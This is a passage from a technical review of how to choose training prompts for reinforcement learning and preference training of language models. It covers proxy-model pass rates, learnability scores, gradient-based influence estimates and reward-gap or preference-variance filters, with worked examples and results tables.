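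Sha and colleagues tested estimates from the two-parameter version in place of the 3B model's pass rates. Over the whole pool, the estimates ranked problems better, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.62 for the pass rates. The gap was smaller inside the useful band, at 0.45 compared with 0.38. Early silent groups were only slightly less common with the estimates, at 12.5% compared with 13.8% over three runs, so ranking the easiest and hardest problems better apparently did little for selection. The method also needs results from many models on the same prompts, which rarely exist for a new dataset, whereas a single proxy can attempt any prompt that a verifier can check.

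### Placing the policy between two models

A simpler way to correct for a shifted scale needs only two reference models, one weak and one strong. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BOTS*, start from both models' pass rates on every prompt. After each training batch, they compare the policy's average pass rate with the averages of the two references on the same prompts:

μ = (policy − weak)/(strong − weak)

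The estimate for a prompt the policy hasn't tried is μ times the strong model's pass rate plus (1 − μ) times the weak model's. Suppose the average pass rates on the latest batch are 0.2 for the weak model, 0.7 for the strong one and 0.4 for the policy. Then μ is 0.4, and a prompt that the weak model solves 10% of the time and the strong one 90% gets an estimate of 0.42. If the policy's average on the same batch were 0.55, μ would be 0.7 and the estimate 0.66.

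The full system mixes these borrowed estimates with the policy's own results, weighting them at 0.1 by default. In mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the mixture needed 72% of the steps to match random selection's best score. Without the borrowed estimates, early selection was hardly better than random, and the run never matched that score. Using the borrowed estimates alone worked early on, but the system later chose more and more prompts that the policy already solved every time, and it needed 99% of the steps to match the score.

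The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. Across six settings covering mathematics, code and logic, with policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the default mixture was 23% to 50% faster than random selection in four and about 5% slower in the other two.

These experiments used a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as references. Their pass rates came with GURU, a training dataset described in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). GURU's developers had run each model 16 times on every problem to filter the dataset. Both references are probably stronger than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, so the formula had to extrapolate below the weaker one. Shen and colleagues found that extrapolation makes the estimates less accurate, and they recommend two references with clearly different abilities, one weaker than the policy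 and one stronger.

### Response length as a shortcut

To avoid marking sixteen attempts at every problem, Sha and colleagues also tried estimating pass rates from the length of an even smaller model's reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B answered each problem once, with a limit of 2,560 tokens. They fitted the conversion from length to pass rate on a tenth of the pool, using the 3B model's success rates. The whole procedure took 800 responses instead of 4,000.

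The length of the reasoning was a weak predictor. The small model hit the token limit on 155 of the 250 problems, and the policy's average pass rate was 11.2% on those and 20.5% on the rest. Among the responses that finished, length predicted no better than chance. Whether a response hit the limit gave an AUC of 0.651, and using the length itself raised that only to 0.665, compared with 0.915 for the 3B model's 16 attempts.

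Length-based estimates were closer to the policy's pass rates on average, with a typical error of 0.12 compared with 0.18 for the 3B model, but they led to worse prompt choices. With them, early silent groups made up 21.7% of the total, slightly more than with no small model. Low average error is a poor test of a selector because a predictor can achieve it on a mostly hard pool by giving nearly every problem a similar low estimate.

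### Learnability scores from another model

In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used a short training run to estimate each prompt's learnability, meaning how much its reward rises with further training, then sampled prompts with higher estimates more often. They also tested whether one model's estimates could guide another's training, which would avoid repeating the short run.

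All the runs in the table used mathematics problems. "Steps needed" is the number of steps a run took to reach uniform sampling's best accuracy, as a share of uniform sampling's steps.

| Policy | Source of the scores | Best accuracy | Average accuracy during training | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (uniform sampling) | 50.6% | 48.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 51.8% | 48.9% | 66.0% |
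| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3% | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B itself | 51.9% | 49.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (uniform sampling) | 53.4% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 51.1% | 87.5% |

Scores from the smaller Qwen3 model were nearly as good as the 4-billion-parameter policy's own. Scores from Llama helped less, and using them gave no higher average accuracy during training than uniform sampling. That fits the idea that models with similar training data learn similar things from the same prompts.

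These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. Each figure averages only two runs, so gaps of a point or less could easily be noise. Inaccurate scores would also do limited harm under this method, because it compresses them so that the highest-scoring prompt is at most 20 times as likely to come up as the lowest, and no prompt is excluded from training. They could do much more harm under ThinkPrior's rule, which takes only the eight top-ranked problems.

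### Different useful prompts at 7B and 1.5B

In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found signs that the most useful prompts differ with model size. They score prompts using attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. To choose the heads, they switched off each of the 784 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in turn and kept the 46 that mattered much more for olympiad-style problems than for simple arithmetic. A prompt's score measures how strongly these heads respond to its text, adjusted for length.

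They scored the problems in DAPO-Math-17K and trained the 7B model on the highest-scoring tenth, the lowest-scoring tenth or a random tenth. They then repeated the experiment with the 1.5B version. The 7B results are averages over five runs, and the 1.5B results are averages over three.

| Training problems | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH-500 | 7B: OlympiadBench | 1.5B: GSM8K | 1.5B: MATH-500 | 1.5B: OlympiadBench |
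|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 84.3 | 69.2 | 37.5 | 77.5 | 65.4 | 31.4 |
| Lowest tenth | 85.8 | 68.6 | 38.4 | 76.5 | 62.4 | 30.6 |
| Random tenth | 83.8 | 69.1 | 36.8 | 76.4 | 63.6 | 30.2 |

The lowest-scoring problems gave the best results for the 7B model on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, but the highest-scoring problems were best for the 1.5B model on all three benchmarks. Chen, Jiao and colleagues suggest that the smaller model can't solve enough of the low-scoring problems to get mixed groups. They didn't test that explanation, and their score is only weakly related to difficulty, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in the 7B model's success rates.

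At 1.5B, the advantage of the highest tenth depends on one of its three runs. That run scored 68.8 on MATH-500, while the other two scored 63.6 and 63.8, about the same as random selection. The same run also produced the lead on the other two benchmarks. At 7B, the advantage of the lowest tenth on GSM8K and OlympiadBench remains when any single run is removed.

They also trained the 1.5B model on the tenth of prompts that scored highest for the 7B model. The 1.5B model then scored 77.3 on GSM8K, 63.1 on MATH-500 and 30.3 on OlympiadBench, about the same as with random selection. This tested transfer from a larger model to a smaller one, but a developer would want the reverse.

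*CircuitLens* measures activity inside a model, not the model's progress in training, so it doesn't directly contradict the learnability results. But it is a reason for caution about any score validated at only one model size.

### Practice at larger scale

Some laboratories already use a smaller model's results to filter prompts for a larger one. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its reasoning models, describes using LN-Super (49 billion parameters) to screen questions for LN-Ultra (253 billion). LN-Super answered each question eight times, and the developers removed every question with a pass rate of 75% or more. They also used the pass rates to order training batches from easier to harder.

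A filter that removes only easy prompts is safer than one that keeps only prompts with mid-range pass rates. If the policy is stronger than the proxy, it will solve most of what the proxy solves reliably, so the discarded prompts were probably of little use. The filter also keeps prompts that the proxy never solved, some of which a stronger policy can learn from. It misses prompts that are too easy for the policy but not for the proxy, so some compute is still wasted. LN-Ultra's training shows that the approach can work at that size, but not how closely the two models' pass rates agreed.

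*R3* (2025) applies the same one-sided rule to training data for reward models. Its smallest model, Qwen3-4B, attempted each example five times without reasoning, and the developers dropped those it got right all five times. That left about 4,000 of the 14,000 examples.

A proxy can also be a different kind of model from the policy. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) trains a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. The researchers chose programming problems partly by using results from ordinary language models, including CodeLlama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. From the AceCode-89K dataset, they kept 11,937 problems on which CodeLlama had given mixed results. This took no new rollouts because the dataset already included those results.

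Measuring pass rates on the model that will be trained avoids the question of whether a smaller model's results carry over. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) did this by generating five rollouts per problem from the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning. It kept problems with a pass rate above zero and at most 80%, lowering the upper limit to 40% where harder problems were wanted. This takes more compute than using a small proxy, and five attempts give only a rough estimate of that model's pass rate.

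Another option is to build the proxy from the policy itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) compares it with versions that keep only 64 or 32 experts. All three models' rewards rose similarly during reinforcement learning, and the 64-expert version stayed closer to the original. Such a proxy shares the policy's earlier training, so its results on individual prompts might be more relevant. Similar average reward curves don't show this, because two models can improve at the same rate by learning to solve different problems.

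### Untested conditions

In the tests of borrowed pass rates and learnability scores, the proxy was at most about five times smaller than the policy. Only the response-length test used a larger gap, with a model about twelve times smaller, and it found little useful signal. A developer training a very large model would save the most compute with a much smaller proxy, perhaps by a factor of 100, but the shift in scale could then be too large to correct. If the policy's log-odds of solving a prompt are 4 higher than the proxy's, a prompt that the policy solves half the time has a pass rate of about 0.018 for the proxy, and all 16 of the proxy's attempts will fail about 75% of the time. Most of the best prompts would then score zero, the same as the impossible ones.

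Sha and colleagues trained their policy with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They leave full-parameter training, other model families and subjects other than mathematics to future work. Updating every weight could make the policy's results diverge from the proxy's sooner, but it could also let the policy's own record replace the proxy's results just as quickly. Zhou and colleagues don't mention LoRA in their training settings, so the lack of a full-parameter test mainly affects borrowed pass rates, not borrowed learnability scores.

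All the transfer experiments used right-or-wrong rewards. With a reward model, the useful quantity is the variance of the scores, and Razin and colleagues showed that this may not carry over from one policy to another. A small model may write some good and some terrible answers to a prompt, so its scores vary widely, while a stronger policy's answers are all about equally good. Before relying on a small model as a proxy when a reward model does the scoring, a developer could have both models answer a hundred or so of the same prompts several times each and check whether their scores vary most on the same ones.

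## Using a short training run to find prompts that improve

A pass rate, whether from the policy or a proxy, describes how often a model solves a prompt now but doesn't show how the model will respond to training. Two problems that the policy solves 5% of the time give mixed groups equally often, but a few hundred steps later the policy may solve one of them 60% of the time and the other still only 5%.

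In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) followed such problems through three training runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Of the problems that the model initially solved less than 10% of the time, 26% improved in all three runs. Another 30% stayed below 10% in all three, although the model had found some correct answers to them during training. To test whether too few correct responses explained the difference, they gave every problem exactly one correct response in each group of eight, reusing old ones where necessary, but the gap between the two sets of problems remained. The gradients of the problems that stayed below 10% also had little in common with those of other problems.

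Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* and found that the stubborn problems do improve, at about a third of the rate of the others. They also found that a small test doesn't reliably identify which problems are stubborn. For two tests of the same model with 16 attempts per problem, they estimated that the lists of hard problems would overlap by only 73% (the problems on both lists as a share of those on either). Reaching 80% takes about 40 attempts per problem, and reaching 90% would take about 242.

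### Earlier scores based on training

The idea of scoring an example by what training can do for it is older than RLVR. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS) for models that learn from labelled examples. They first train a small model on held-out data. Each candidate example then gets the score

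current model's loss − held-out model's loss

where loss measures how badly a model predicts the label. Suppose the current model already predicts a label well, and the two losses are 0.1 and 0.1. The score is 0. A mislabelled photograph might have losses of 3.0 and 2.9, because no other data helps to predict a wrong label, so it scores only 0.1. An example with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 scores 1.5, since the held-out model has shown that it can be learned. On a million clothing photographs from the web, RHO-LOSS matched uniform sampling in 18 times fewer steps.

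The advantage disappeared in language-model pretraining. *No Train No Gain* (2023) gave every method the same computing time, and after 24 hours of training RHO-LOSS had a higher loss than the baseline, 2.16 against 2.10. Even when selection time wasn't counted, its loss was only slightly lower than the baseline's, and it did worse on a set of language tasks. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) adapted the score to reinforcement learning.

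Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, applied a related idea to RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 problems for several epochs (an epoch is one pass through the whole set) and recorded each problem's average reward r_k in epoch k. The score compares this curve with the average curve of all problems, m_k:

score = 1 − Σ(r_k − m_k)² / Σ(1 − m_k)²

If the average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, a problem with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.98, and one that the model always solves scores 0. Training on the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 gave an average of 58.1 on three benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for the full set and 49.4 for 1,389 random problems.

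This score doesn't measure improvement. A problem whose reward stayed at 0.5 in all three epochs would score 0.90, so the rule may work mainly by removing problems whose rewards stay near the top or bottom. When Li and colleagues selected for steady improvement instead, the average was 54.9, with a somewhat smaller set. Their method also needs a long run over the whole pool first, so it can save compute only on later runs.

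### Six reward patterns

Zhou and colleagues designed TrajVal to measure improvement directly, using a much shorter training run. They first did a longer run to see how rewards change, training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 20 epochs on 2,048 mathematics problems and sorting the reward curves into six patterns.

| Pattern | Reward during training | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Rose steadily by more than 0.4 | 200 |
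| Sluggish | Rose by 0.15 to 0.4, or fluctuated widely | 394 |
| Ineffective | Changed little | 253 |
| Mastered | Started above 0.9 | 659 |
| Unlearned | Was still below 0.1 at the end | 527 |
| Forgetting | Fell by more than 0.05 | 15 |

They class the first three patterns as learnable, though the third fits that label less well. The 847 problems that show these patterns make up 41% of the pool. Training on only these problems matched the final accuracy of training on the full pool in 3.6 times fewer steps.

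To test whether a problem keeps its pattern from one run to the next, they trained the model on two random sets of 512 problems that had 256 problems in common. They measured agreement on the shared problems with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.776 for the six patterns and 0.879 for the two classes, learnable or not, which means the runs put roughly 94% of the shared problems in the same class. Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results, 0.762 and 0.872.

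Some of this agreement is easy to achieve. The mastered problems had rewards above 0.9 from the start, so a pass-rate test would have identified them without training.

### From a short run to sampling weights

TrajVal replaces the long run with a short one on a small sample:

1. Draw 512 prompts at random from the training pool. For DAPO-Math-17K, this is about 3%.
2. Train a copy of the policy on them for 20 epochs.
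3. Test every prompt in the pool on the original model and on the trained copy. Call the two pass rates "early" and "late".
4. Give each prompt the score s = (1 − early) × max(0, late − early).
5. Turn the score into a weight, w = max(s^0.3, 0.05), and draw prompts for the main run in proportion to their weights.

The first factor in the score is higher for prompts with more room to improve, and the second is zero for any prompt that didn't improve. The exponent of 0.3 compresses the scores so that a few prompts don't dominate. The minimum weight of 0.05 is the sampling floor. The table works through an example in which three invented prompts make up the whole pool.

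| Prompt | Early | Late | Score | Weight | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375 | 0.745 | 68.8% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0 = 0 | 0.05 | 4.6% |
| C | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.016 | 0.287 | 26.5% |

A and B have the same starting pass rate, but the system draws A about 15 times as often. Without compression, it would draw A 96% of the time and B none of the time.

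Compression also magnifies noise. Suppose each test uses 16 attempts and a prompt's true pass rate stays at 0.5. The second test will beat the first by luck about 43% of the time, and a single extra correct answer raises the prompt's weight from 0.05 to 0.35. Zhou and colleagues compared the short run's estimates with the long run's and found rank correlations of 0.94 for the early pass rates and 0.88 for the late ones. Both correlations can be high even when the short run gives a poor estimate of the gain, which is the difference between the early and late pass rates.

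With TrajVal's weights, Qwen3-1.7B reached a peak accuracy of 41.1% in mathematics, compared with 39.7% for uniform sampling, and matched uniform sampling's peak in 66% of the steps. On logic puzzles, the peak rose from 18.3% to 19.0%. The largest speedup was on logic puzzles with Qwen3-4B, which needed 40% of the steps. TrajVal's weights can also be multiplied by those of a selector that adapts during training. Adding them to BOTS and GRESO raised peak accuracy in all eight comparisons on Qwen models, by between 0.04 and 1.1 points. Gains on Llama-3.2-3B were smaller and less consistent.

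### Separating gain from starting pass rate

The score contains the starting pass rate, so these results don't show that the gain itself matters. To test this, Zhou and colleagues sorted prompts into three bands by starting pass rate and split each band in half by gain, so the two halves had almost identical average starting pass rates. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B separately on each half.

| Subject and band | Average starting pass rate | Average gain, lower and upper half | Peak accuracy, lower half | Peak accuracy, upper half |
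|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, low | 0.002 | 0.01 and 0.11 | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| Mathematics, middle | 0.166 | 0.06 and 0.29 | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| Mathematics, high | 0.68 | 0.05 and 0.20 | 38.7% | 39.8% |
| Logic, low | 0.000 | 0.00 and 0.08 | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| Logic, middle | 0.007 | 0.04 and 0.14 | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Logic, high | 0.47 | 0.30 and 0.46 | 19.4% | 19.8% |

Training on prompts with larger gains produced a better model in all six bands. The most striking gap, 9.6 points for the hardest mathematics problems, is probably exaggerated, since accuracy averaged over the whole run differed by only 1.7 points.

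The halves also match only on measured pass rates, which may hide real differences in difficulty. If the model's true pass rate on a problem is 5%, it will fail all of 16 attempts 44% of the time, and the problem will look impossible. That problem is then more likely than a truly impossible one to show a gain in the second test, even if the model hasn't improved. Chakma and colleagues found that such hidden differences were common. Of 218 hard problems that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts. Some of the upper half's advantage may therefore come from problems that were easier all along.

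A second experiment suggests that the gain adds little to peak accuracy. On mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B peaked at 40.84% with weights based only on the starting pass rate, which need no short training run. It peaked at 40.86% with weights based only on the gain and at 41.05% with the full score. Zhou and colleagues also list a peak of 40.35% for the full score with what appear to be the same settings, so differences this small could easily be noise. Including the gain improved speed more. The full score needed 66% as many steps as uniform sampling, compared with 86% for the starting pass rate alone.

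In mathematics, a short run on 256 prompts gave no improvement over uniform sampling, and one on 1,024 prompts helped less than one on 512. A larger sample should do at least as well, so the smaller gain from 1,024 prompts is another sign that the results are noisy. In logic, all three sample sizes beat uniform sampling by similar amounts, with peaks between 18.9% and 19.2%.

### What the short run costs

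Zhou and colleagues' settings suggest that, for a single run, computing the scores uses more compute than it saves, although they argue that the saving is far larger. The main mathematics run took 271 steps of 64 prompts each. Reaching uniform sampling's peak in 66% of the steps saves at most 93 steps. The short run passes through 512 prompts 20 times, which takes 160 steps at the same batch size.

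The method also requires testing the whole pool twice. With one attempt per prompt, the two tests together would generate as many responses as 34 training steps. With 16 attempts per prompt, as in training, each test would generate as many as the entire main run. The short run could be shorter, because the ranking of prompts at epoch 14 had a correlation of 0.85 with the final ranking, but 14 epochs still take 112 steps. The method is worthwhile only when a developer uses the scores for several runs or for other models in the same family.

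The evidence is also limited to mathematics and logic, with models of up to 8 billion parameters and two training runs per result. Every answer was scored as either right or wrong. A reward model's scores may have no fixed maximum, so TrajVal would need a new definition of the factor (1 − early) to use them.

### Influence estimates

TrajVal's short run uses only about 3% of the pool, so for most prompts the gain measures how much the policy improves on them by training on *other* prompts. But a developer wants to know how much training on a given prompt would improve results elsewhere. Influence estimates, which are computed from gradients, are meant to measure this.

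Let J(θ) be the policy's expected reward on a chosen target set, where θ stands for the model's weights, and let g_target be its gradient. Let g_x be the gradient of the expected reward on a training prompt x. A training step of size η on that prompt changes the weights by ηg_x. If the step is small,

J(θ + ηg_x) ≈ J(θ) + η(g_target · g_x)

The dot product g_target · g_x is the prompt's influence, which a pass rate doesn't measure. For example, if a model has only two weights and the target gradient is (1, 2), a prompt with gradient (2, 1) has an influence of 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, so training on it should help. A prompt with gradient (2, −1) has an influence of 0, and one with gradient (−1, −1) has an influence of −3, so training on the last one should do harm.

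The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order, so for small steps, the prompts that benefit most from training on a random sample are also the ones that would most benefit the sample. This may be why TrajVal's gain is useful, although its 160 steps go well beyond the small step this argument assumes. The argument also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that stubborn problems have gradients unlike those of other problems.

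Computing g_x normally requires fresh rollouts. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called CROPI. Before training, the starting model writes several responses to every prompt, and CROPI reuses them at each later checkpoint. It weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. To save memory, it keeps a random 1% of the gradient's entries and compresses those further. It ranks prompts by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both gradients to length 1. The policy trains on the top 10% for 200 steps, and then CROPI ranks the whole pool again.

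The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a pool of 47,000 mathematics problems. The target sets were up to 100 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, and the final tests excluded these problems.

| Training data | Average on GSM8K and MATH after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Full pool | 69.4% |
| Random 10%, redrawn every 200 steps | 68.0% |
| Top 10% by influence, chosen once | 68.7% |
| CROPI | 70.3% |

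Both the ranking and the repeated selection seem to matter. CROPI needed 2.66 times fewer steps than training on the full pool and reached 70% accuracy in 2.17 times less time. The difference in accuracy was smaller when both methods trained for a fixed 24 hours, with CROPI ahead by 0.6 points.

Because CROPI reuses old responses, a prompt's estimated gradient is zero at every later checkpoint if the starting model's responses to it were all right or all wrong. This left about 19,000 of the 47,000 problems to choose from. A problem that was too hard at the start stays excluded even when the policy has become able to solve it half the time. The other estimated gradients are only roughly right. Zhu and colleagues compared estimated gradients with gradients from fresh rollouts on 50 problems after 200 steps. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for 40 of the problems, but only 29% of the problems'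 closest matches were the same under both methods.

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead generates fresh rollouts before each selection. One experiment replaced the rewards on half the training problems with coin flips. These problems appear to have a pass rate of 0.5, so they made up 82% of the problems chosen by a selector that targets that rate. They made up 18% of GradAlign's selection, because random rewards don't push the policy in a consistent direction. On competition problems, the model trained with the pass-rate selector scored 15.2%, the one trained with GradAlign scored 44.4%, and the one trained on randomly selected problems scored 37.2%.

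This protection against bad rewards requires generating many responses. GradAlign uses 16 rollouts for each of 5,120 candidates and keeps 1,280 of them. Yang and colleagues report about 65% extra compute, but they train with 128 rollouts for each selected problem. With 16 training rollouts each, selection would generate about four times as many responses as training. The method also needs a trusted target set that resembles the intended use, though the set can be small. With ten target problems from the Countdown puzzle, training on prompts that GradAlign selected from a mixed pool reached 32.7% accuracy on Countdown, compared with 10.4% for random selection.

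## Predicting reward gaps for preference training

When a developer builds DPO pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, a prompt's value depends partly on its *reward gap*, the difference between those two scores.

A small gap makes the label unreliable. Suppose each score equals the response's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A response that is better than another by 0.2 then gets the higher score only about 61% of the time, compared with more than 99% of the time if it is better by 2.

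A large gap makes the label clearer, but the policy may have already learned the lesson. In each update, DPO multiplies a pair's gradient by σ(−m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and

m = β[log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

Here π is the policy's probability for a response, π_ref is the reference model's, and β is a constant. The margin m measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen response. The weight is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4. The policy and reference model usually start out identical, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, whatever its reward gap. A pair can therefore have a large reward gap even if the policy hasn't learned to prefer the chosen response.

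### From the gap to the spread

Nobody can know before generation which responses the policy will write, but the spread of their rewards may be predictable. Suppose a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2·s, and its average size is 2s/√π, or 1.13s. The expected gap grows with the number of responses:

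| Responses | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13s |
| 5 | 2.33s |
| 8 | 2.85s |
| 64 | about 4.7s |

The average reward doesn't appear in these figures, so predicting the gap means predicting s. Even with the exact value of s, predictions of individual gaps would often be wrong. The gap typically differs from its expected value by 29% with eight responses and by 76% with two.

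The same idea applies to right-or-wrong rewards. The reward gap is 1 when a group contains both right and wrong responses and 0 otherwise, so the expected gap is U(p), the probability of a mixed group.

Real rewards often aren't normally distributed. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes two-peaked distributions among 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and also found departures from the normal curve. If half of a prompt's responses score exactly 0 and half score exactly 4, s is 2 and the expected gap among eight responses is 3.97, or about 2s, compared with 2.85s for a normal distribution. The chance of seeing a rare failure depends even more on the number of responses. A failure that occurs once in 100 responses turns up in 8% of groups of eight but in 47%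 of groups of 64.

### A gap made of noise

Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected gap is 2.85 × 0.5, or 1.42, although there is nothing to learn. DPO would still train the policy to prefer one response to another. Generating more responses makes this worse by increasing the expected gap, which is about 2.3 for 64 responses.

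Responses to most prompts also differ in true quality. If true quality has standard deviation t and the errors have standard deviation e, the scores have standard deviation √(t² + e²). For normal distributions, the gap in true quality is on average t²/(t² + e²) of the gap in scores. The table uses eight responses and e = 0.5.

| True spread t | Expected gap in scores | Expected gap in true quality |
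|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.59 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 3.18 | 2.55 |

The first two prompts have nearly the same expected gap in scores, and neither offers much to learn. The problem is worse if the reward model makes larger errors on some prompts than on others. Eight equally good responses scored with an error of 0.8 have an expected gap of 2.28, so a selector that picks prompts with large gaps would choose that prompt over the one in the third row.

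Scoring the same response again doesn't reduce the error, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score. The errors come from features such as wording or layout that affect the score without affecting quality. If one reward model picks the best and worst responses and a second measures the gap between them, errors that the two don't share average out to zero. A bias that both share, such as one toward long answers, remains.

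### Studies that favour large gaps

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduced eva, an early method of this kind. It generates several responses to each prompt, measures the reward gap between the best and the worst, and samples prompts in proportion to their gaps. A language model then rewrites the chosen prompts into new ones for the next round of training.

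They tested eva on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already had one round of DPO. The table shows the results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests on which a judge model compares the tested model's answers with a baseline model's.

| Prompts favoured for rewriting | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% |
| All equally | 57.5% |
| Large gap | 60.1% |
| Small gap | 52.3% |
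| Large reward variance | 54.8% |

Prompts with large gaps clearly worked better than those with small gaps. The last row is puzzling because variance and gap should rank prompts in much the same order, yet favouring high variance did worse than treating all prompts equally. This may be because variance grows with the square of the spread. A prompt with three times the spread is about three times as likely to be picked under the gap rule but about nine times as likely under the variance rule, so a few extreme prompts can dominate. Some of the difference may also be due to chance.

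Much of eva's gain came from rewriting. When the model trained on the selected prompts without rewriting them, it scored 55.3% to 56.1%, and part of that gain may come simply from a second round of training. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, the same runs scored slightly below the starting model, at about 54% compared with 55%. (AlpacaEval 2 figures here are win rates adjusted for answer length, because judges tend to favour long answers.)

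Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure the spread differently. They turn the difference between each pair of rewards into a probability that one response is preferred, then average the squared distance of these probabilities from one half:

PVar = average of (σ(r_i − r_j) − ½)²

PVar is 0 when all responses score the same and cannot exceed 0.25. When PVar is computed from the policy's own implicit rewards, the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is provably at most a constant times the cube root of PVar. In practice, PVar is computed with a separate reward model, which adds error terms to the bound. The bound is only an upper limit, so a high PVar allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

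PVar uses all the responses, while the gap uses only two. Suppose one prompt's five responses score 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another's score 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. The first prompt has the larger gap but the lower PVar, 0.093 versus 0.123. A single outlier, which may be a scoring error, affects PVar less than it affects the gap.

Guo and colleagues generated five responses per prompt and trained on either the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

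| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

Selecting prompts with high PVar worked best in all four comparisons. In six further comparisons, it beat selecting prompts with the largest reward gaps by 0.4 to 2.1 points. In two of those six, selecting the largest gaps did worse than selecting the lowest PVar. Guo and colleagues report that PVar's advantage over gap selection grows with a small, less reliable reward model, but in their results the advantage was no larger with a 1-billion-parameter reward model than with a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller model still worked well enough for selection, and scoring with it takes less compute.

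### Studies that favour small gaps

Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP) reverses the rule. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, start from the idea that a vague or broken prompt leaves the model guessing, so its responses vary widely and some are poor. RIP keeps a prompt only if it passes three tests:

- the rejected response has a high reward;
- the rejected response is long;
- the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is small.

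In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each of the three tests used the median as its threshold, and 4,538 prompts passed all three. WildBench, in the last column, is another benchmark of real user requests.

| Training set | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
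| All prompts, best and worst responses | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| All prompts, rejected response from the bottom quarter | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP also raised a 70-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9. RIP's gains are much larger than PVar's, but it saves compute on the DPO updates, not on generation. The smaller model required 1.28 million responses, or about 282 for each prompt kept.

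The second row suggests that part of the problem comes from the pairs rather than the prompts. Without removing any prompts, replacing the worst response with another poor one gave more than half of RIP's improvement on Arena-Hard and about three quarters of it on WildBench, though it didn't help on AlpacaEval 2.

The small-gap test may also contribute less than the other two. GPT-4 Turbo rated 31.6% of the original prompts as low quality. The gap test alone reduced this only to 26.5%, while the test for a high rejected reward reduced it to 7.9%. Using all three tests left no low-quality prompts, but it also removed every prompt in the set that had led GPT-4 to refuse on safety grounds.

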